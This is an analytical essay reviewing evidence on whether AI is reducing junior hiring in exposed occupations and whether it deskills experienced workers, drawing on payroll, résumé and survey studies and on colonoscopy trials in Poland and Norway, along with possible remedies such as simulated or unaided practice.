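The best-known evidence that employers are hiring fewer juniors comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that, after allowing for shocks to individual firms, employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent in relative terms for workers aged 22 to 25 but remained stable for experienced workers.

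Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since extended the analysis in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to June 2026 and now emphasise a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the others. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from 15 per cent in July 2025. The gap comes from slower hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them.

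The pipeline argument predicts this pattern, but AI may not be the main cause. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations halves, from 18 percentage points to 9, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. Something other than AI, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, may have hurt graduate jobs. Or AI may hurt graduates because it is good at the formal knowledge they learned at university, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect. Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020, and the first 13 of those only reversed the boom.

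The decline is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP records but 2.2 points in a large government survey, small enough to be due to chance. A summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), traces the discrepancy mainly to education, healthcare and public administration.

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations, using the résumés of about 65 million American workers. As Gan reports, they identified firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work. Junior employment at these firms fell by about 9 per cent relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023, again because of slower hiring, while the trend in senior employment did not change. But the firms that chose to adopt AI may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

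Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains more of the decline in junior hiring than AI does. They used data on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely jobs people can do from home, so a study that measures only one exposure may pick up the effect of the other. An increase of two standard deviations in either exposure, analysed separately, predicted a fall of about five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler included both exposures, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

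Remote work could reduce junior hiring because juniors are harder to supervise and learn less at a distance. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which software engineers received 18.3 per cent more feedback when they worked near their colleagues. They also examined firms and regions that had actually offered remote work and found a similar fall in junior hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly adjusted the payroll data for remote work, and their 18-point gap shrank only to 15. They suggest that the results differ because Lambert and Schindler rely on online profiles and advertisements. The two studies also define juniors differently. Both causes could be at work. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work made routine office tasks easier to automate. It also notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in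 early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

A general hiring slowdown is another possible cause, because young people depend more on new vacancies than people who already have jobs do. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes an argument that some estimates of lost entry-level work reflect such a slowdown. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start work younger and the most and least exposed occupations recruit more similarly.

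Gan found no effect on young workers in a national household survey from 2019 to 2025. After 2022, people aged 22 to 30 in production-heavy occupations did not become less likely to be in work, relative to those aged 35 to 64. The test could have detected a change of about 0.8 percentage points, but it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the survey doesn't show hiring. A graduate who couldn't find an accounting job and works in a café counts as employed in a different occupation.

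A trainee kept out by remote work reduces the number of future reviewers as much as one kept out by AI, but the remedy depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler are fairly optimistic, because employers can learn to supervise and develop juniors who work remotely. It would be harder to restore training that depended on work no customer would now pay a person to do.

The size of the future shortage is also uncertain. The 19 per cent shortfall is close to the one-fifth fall in the invented profession, but some of the missing young people may enter the same occupations at 27 instead of 23. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that employers use entry-level posts to screen workers, teach them the firm's routines and build a pool of candidates for promotion. Its data don't cover training or later careers, so they can't show whether today's juniors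 are learning less.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Experts who already have a skill may lose it if AI does part of the work. *Augmentation or erosion* reviewed the research on clinicians and found direct evidence of this in only one study, on colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before AI came into routine use and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

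Lost skill isn't the only possible explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. More than half of the later patients had colonoscopies that used AI, and they may have differed from the patients who didn't. Osmani also doubts that a doctor with over 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

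The letters that the journal published alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) offer some support for that idea. One letter cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI, perhaps because they were waiting for its marks. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their own study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

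*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a replication, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
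|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but the remaining gain almost disappears once the analysis adjusts for which doctors did the colonoscopies. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase.

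The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian figures are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. If the problem is a habit of waiting for the AI's marks, it might fade once the marks are gone for good.

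Both studies tested a mild form of automation, in which the doctors still steered the camera and examined the bowel in every patient, so they kept practising most of the task. The World Economic Forum describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. She gets much less practice at writing contracts than these doctors got at colonoscopy, so the studies are weak evidence of whether she would still notice a missing clause.

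### Replacing the lost practice

Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice with AI to help people find their talents and master a field sooner. A trainee could see more rare errors in a week on a simulator than in a year at work, and find out at once which ones she missed. In Gan's first equation, this would be a new source of practice that doesn't depend on s. To show that simulated practice works, researchers would have to find that people trained this way catch as many errors in real AI output as people who learned on the job, including kinds of error that the simulator left out. They could test this by randomly assigning trainees to the two methods and giving everyone the same AI drafts to review.

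Trainees might also learn from AI while they do real work. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six newly trained Polish doctors, three of whom had learned colonoscopy with AI. Each then did 1,000 colonoscopies without it. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, compared with 30.3 per cent for the others. They also took about a minute longer to examine the bowel, which may be a good habit the AI taught them. But the study compared only six doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite rates of 14 to 36 per cent among trainees elsewhere, so a gap of five points could easily reflect who was in each group.

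Another remedy is to have people do some cases without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule such practice, either in routine work or in simulation, and to separately measure doctors' performance with and without AI. The World Economic Forum compares this to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers how doctors should acquire and maintain competence.

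Unaided practice takes time and can put patients at risk. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about eight more patients per hundred when they had AI. If AI caused the whole difference, doctors in training would miss polyps in about eight more patients for every hundred they examined without it, unless someone checked again with AI. In office work, the main drawback is the extra time. In OpenAI's study of professional tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an AI's version. Doing one task in ten by hand would raise the average from 109 minutes to about 139, not counting time spent fixing the AI's work. Supporters of unaided practice would have to show that it helps reviewers catch enough extra AI errors to justify the risk and the added time, and how many unaided cases that takes.

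Employers may not pay for training even if it works. Lambert and Schindler describe a field experiment in which hiring an inexperienced worker revealed how able she was. Other employers could use that information too, so she gained more from it than the firm that had taken the risk. A firm that pays for a trainee's unaided cases has the same problem if a rival can hire her as soon as she becomes a good reviewer. A professional body could reduce this problem by requiring licence candidates to complete a set number of unaided cases, but somebody would still have to pay for them.

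Higher pay for scarce reviewers should attract more people, but it may come too late, because people who are attracted only once there is a shortage will need years of training before they can help. More applicants also don't help unless employers create posts in which to train them. American radiologists are already very well paid, yet the federal projection still shows a shortage of them in 2038. Wages also show little sign of responding early, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between AI exposure and the starting pay of young workers.

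Higher pay could work faster by persuading experienced reviewers to retire later. But in the invented profession, the average senior career would have to lengthen from about 30 years to 38 for later retirement alone to make up for the missing novices.
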